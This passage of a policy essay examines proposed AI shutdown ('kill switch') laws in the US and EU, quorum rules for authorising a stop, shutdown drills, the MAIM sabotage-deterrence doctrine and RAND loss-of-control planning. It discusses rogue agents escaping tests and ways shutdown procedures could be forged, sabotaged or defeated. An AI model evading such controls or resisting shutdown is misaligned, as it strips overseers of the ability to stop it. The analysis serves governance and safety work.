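Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would leave the switch with the developer. He asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul feared the requirement would extend to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the subject first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. Paul's concern about breadth is reasonable, but thresholds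 like those in Lieu's bill would exempt a doctor's prescription checker. Kennedy's approach does little about a developer that refuses to use its own switch.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is mainly about finding agents. It would have NIST write standards for listing the agents on a network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and revoking their access (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. This would help with the second step of the Brown University ladder, where administrators have to know an agent's credentials before they can cancel them. Some of the bill's supporters, such as Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, sell network security and stand to gain from it.

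The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closest to covering an unreleased model. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. As introduced, the bill would also prevent states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. A summary Trahan published on 19 November describes a version that would keep stricter state laws, leaving California freer to act on its panel's advice.

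The Senate has made less progress. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not manage to introduce a joint bill before the November election.

### Opposition in Washington and London

President Donald Trump opposes such laws. WLRN reports that in September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that the regulation AI executives were requesting could bankrupt them. He also wants American companies to stay ahead of China, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The British government has not taken up the idea either. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models.

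Yet Trump's own Commerce Department had already caused a shutdown in June, when its export-control order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Kahn (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as people abroad, and DW reports that it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

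The administration therefore has a shutdown power in practice, although Congress designed it for another purpose. This power gives companies less protection than Lieu's bill would, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. DW also reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

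### The European Union's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to let the person overseeing the system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then come to a halt "in a safe state". A chatbot can stop in mid-sentence, but a system that controls a crane has to put down its load first. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems with uses the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

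National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, and give it at most 15 working days to comply. That deadline is suitable for a faulty hiring tool but far too long for an agent that is breaking into computers.

For general-purpose models, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure has no fixed timetable. It usually starts with a request for information or an evaluation, and the Commission may discuss remedies with the developer before it demands anything. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so, like Lieu's bill, it largely doesn't cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test.

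### Objections to kill switches

A mechanism for shutting down a model could also be used to sabotage it, and how serious that risk is depends mainly on the design. The risk is serious for remote controls built into chips, where one stolen key might halt machines around the world. It is much smaller under Lieu's bill, which gives the government no electronic connection to anyone's servers. Officials would send an order, and the company's own staff would carry it out. An attacker could forge the order, so the company should confirm it by calling a number it already has. A dishonest employee could still misuse the stop command, but every operator that can turn off its own servers already faces that danger.

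Any kill switch that works causes a sudden loss of service, so whether a shutdown is worthwhile depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how long a mistake would last. If a shutdown costs customers $50 million a day and would prevent $1 billion of damage in a real incident, a one-day shutdown is justified when the alarm has more than a 5 per cent chance of being real. If officials need seven days to lift a mistaken order, as they might under Lieu's bill, the shutdown costs $350 million and the chance must exceed 35 per cent. A quicker review would let officials act on weaker evidence, and so would fallbacks, which reduce the daily cost.

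Governments could use shutdown powers against companies they dislike, or to gain control over what models say. The Fable 5 case gives some reason for concern. Fortune (2026) reports that, when the restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. That phrase could refer to security flaws or to the political opinions the model expresses.

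Lieu's bill offers some protection through the report to Congress and the right to go to court. But the Secretary who issued the order also decides the first appeal, and the order has no expiry date. A shutdown order could instead follow the better rule used in US federal courts, where an emergency order issued without hearing the other side normally lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it.

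Anthropic has also asked for legislation. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had just lost two products to a less formal process, so it had a stake in getting a better one. But its case is sound, because rejecting the kill-switch bills would leave the export-control power in place. Any law that lets officials order a shutdown will still carry some risk of abuse. Kennedy's bill avoids that risk only because it doesn't let officials overrule a developer.

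The last objection is that no single switch exists. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that a company would have to disable or slow several technical processes, and that the government would still depend on the company's cooperation. No design can get around this or stop copies whose location nobody knows. Colgan and colleagues also found little in the proposals about how anyone would carry out an order. A kill switch could still be useful for a model on a known company's servers, but an official who believed in a single switch might fail to prepare anything else.

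### Who should be able to press it

A company can reduce the danger of misuse by requiring more than one person to agree to a shutdown. If it requires too many, it may not reach them all in time. Consider five people who can authorise a stop. Each has an 80 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes, and a 1 per cent chance of secretly working for an attacker:

| People who must agree | Chance that enough answer | Chance that attackers control enough |
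|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.001% |
| All 5 | 32.8% | Practically zero |

With these numbers, the best rule is to require two of the five people to order a shutdown. This makes a wrongful stop about 50 times less likely than if one person could order it alone, and it almost always works in time. The calculation assumes that the five people are independent. If they all receive the alarm through the same telephone system, one fault could make all of them unreachable, so each needs a second means of contact.

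Restarting an AI model should be harder than stopping it, because a mistaken restart could let a dangerous model continue, while a mistaken stop may interrupt service for a few hours. A company might let two people stop a model but require four, including someone from outside the team that built it, to restart it. The law could similarly let the company stop its model at any time and let the government order a stop for a limited period, but require a court to approve anything longer. This would protect the company against a long, politically motivated shutdown while letting officials overrule it for a few days.

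### Drills and outside testers

A company may have the right people and commands for a shutdown on paper, but they may still fail in practice. Lieu's bill requires a company to maintain the ability to shut down, but not to practise doing so. The department doesn't have to check that a shutdown works until it has ordered one in a real emergency, though it could add drills when it writes the detailed rules. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2026.

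A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown procedure is reliable. If a company runs one each quarter for a year and all four succeed, the procedure could still fail about half the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 30 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. Drills are therefore mainly useful for finding faults, and difficult drills expose more of them. Testers could call at three in the morning, declare one of the authorised people unreachable, or forbid the use of the company's own network. To avoid interrupting customers, the company could stop only the servers in one region and move their work elsewhere.

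The testers should come from outside the company. Its own staff know which weaknesses would be embarrassing and may plan the exercise to avoid them. The outside reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring, described earlier, found faults that the companies had missed. Independent monitors like those Newsom's experts were considering could run unannounced shutdown drills as part of their audits. Because these monitors would need access to sensitive systems, the company would have to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

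### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A government can order its own companies to stop, but not a rival country's. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rival governments would instead sabotage each other's AI projects. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

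They argue that a state would fear a rival that was close to building AI far more capable than people. The rival might gain an overwhelming military advantage if it kept control of the system, or endanger everybody if it lost control. Both outcomes threaten the state's survival, so it has a strong reason to keep the project from succeeding. It could start with spying and covert tampering, go on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each side knows that the other can do this, neither should gain by racing ahead alone. The three authors think this situation largely exists already, because AI projects need large, visible sites that are easy to damage.

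They want governments to make the threat of attack more stable. Governments could tell one another which projects would provoke an attack, agree on the order in which they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection so that nobody attacks an ordinary project by mistake.

Whether the threat deters anybody depends mainly on how likely sabotage is to work. Give a successful project a value of 10 to the state that attempts it and let a sabotaged one cost it 5. With s as the chance that sabotage succeeds, the expected value of trying is

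10(1 − s) − 5s = 10 − 15s

The attempt is worthwhile if s, the chance of sabotage, is below two-thirds. If s is 80 per cent, the state expects to lose 2 and should stay out of the race. If better protection cuts s to 40 per cent, the state expects to gain 4 and should go ahead. The numbers are invented, but better protection would make the attempt more attractive with other numbers too.

A site built to SL5 would therefore weaken the deterrent. Vetted staff, inspected parts and isolated networks would make covert sabotage much harder, so a rival might have to choose between accepting the project and bombing it. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so threatening to do so is less believable than threatening to damage its cooling pumps with a cyberattack. The site's secrecy would also prevent outsiders from seeing what is being built there.

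Building a hardened site could be dangerous. The draft SL5 standard aims for readiness by 2028 or 2029, and a rival that expected sabotage to be less likely to succeed after that would have a reason to attack earlier. Supporters of MAIM can reply that construction is slow and visible, which leaves time for negotiation, and that even a well-guarded site needs electricity and cooling, some of which usually comes from outside the protected rooms. Both replies are reasonable, but the second becomes weaker as more sites generate their own power.

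Critics have other doubts about the comparison with nuclear weapons. An early-warning satellite can detect a missile launch, but an important advance in AI might be a software change that nobody outside the company notices. A state might then attack too late, or attack a harmless project because it misread the signs. Sabotage may also delay a project by only a few months, because a developer that keeps copies of its weights and software can continue at another site. The attacker would have to strike repeatedly, risking war each time.

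Nuclear deterrence also threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on what it thinks a rival is about to achieve. A government may never have to carry out a threat of retaliation, but to enforce MAIM it may have to attack a country that has not attacked anybody. Supporters can answer that states have sabotaged foreign weapons programmes before without starting a major war, as with Stuxnet, and that both sides will probably consider such attacks whether or not the policy has a name. The critics seem right that MAIM is an unstable basis for peace, but their objections do not remove the incentive for sabotage.

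An agreed stop would be safer than a forced one, because if two governments could each verify that the other had paused, neither would need to damage anything. Verification would depend on inspectors and on the hardware checks discussed earlier. A reliable domestic shutdown procedure would also help, since a government can only promise a pause it can enforce on its own companies. But that procedure would be an attractive target, because triggering it would be the easiest way for a rival to disable the project.

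### RAND's plans for losing control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a RAND report, treats the loss of control over an AI system as an emergency to plan for, much like an epidemic or a large cyberattack. It considers how people would detect such an incident, warn somebody with the power to act, contain the system, and limit the damage. It recommends that developers and governments agree in advance on what counts as a loss of control, which signs should prompt a warning, and who must be told.

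The bills of 2026 supply parts of this plan. Lieu's bill defines loss of control, although very broadly, and names the official who decides. The Stop Rogue AI Act would improve detection on ordinary companies' networks. The weakest part is passing on the warning, because Lieu's bill sets a 15-day deadline. Requiring a phone call to a named officer within an hour, with the full report to follow, would remove most of the delay and add little burden.

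Planners also have to allow for agents that run in several countries. If the invoice agent from the earlier example ran on machines in Virginia and Ireland, an American order to its developer could stop both copies. If the developer had lost control of the Irish machines, American officials would need help from Irish and perhaps EU officials, who work under different laws and whose office might be closed for the night. The American officials could settle in advance whom to call and what evidence the other side would accept, and practise making the call.

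Such contacts are even more important between rivals. When a large data centre suddenly fails, its government may not know whether the cause is a broken pump, a rogue model or foreign sabotage. Under the logic of MAIM, suspected sabotage could lead to retaliation, so officials would need a way to ask the other government quickly and some reason to believe the answer.
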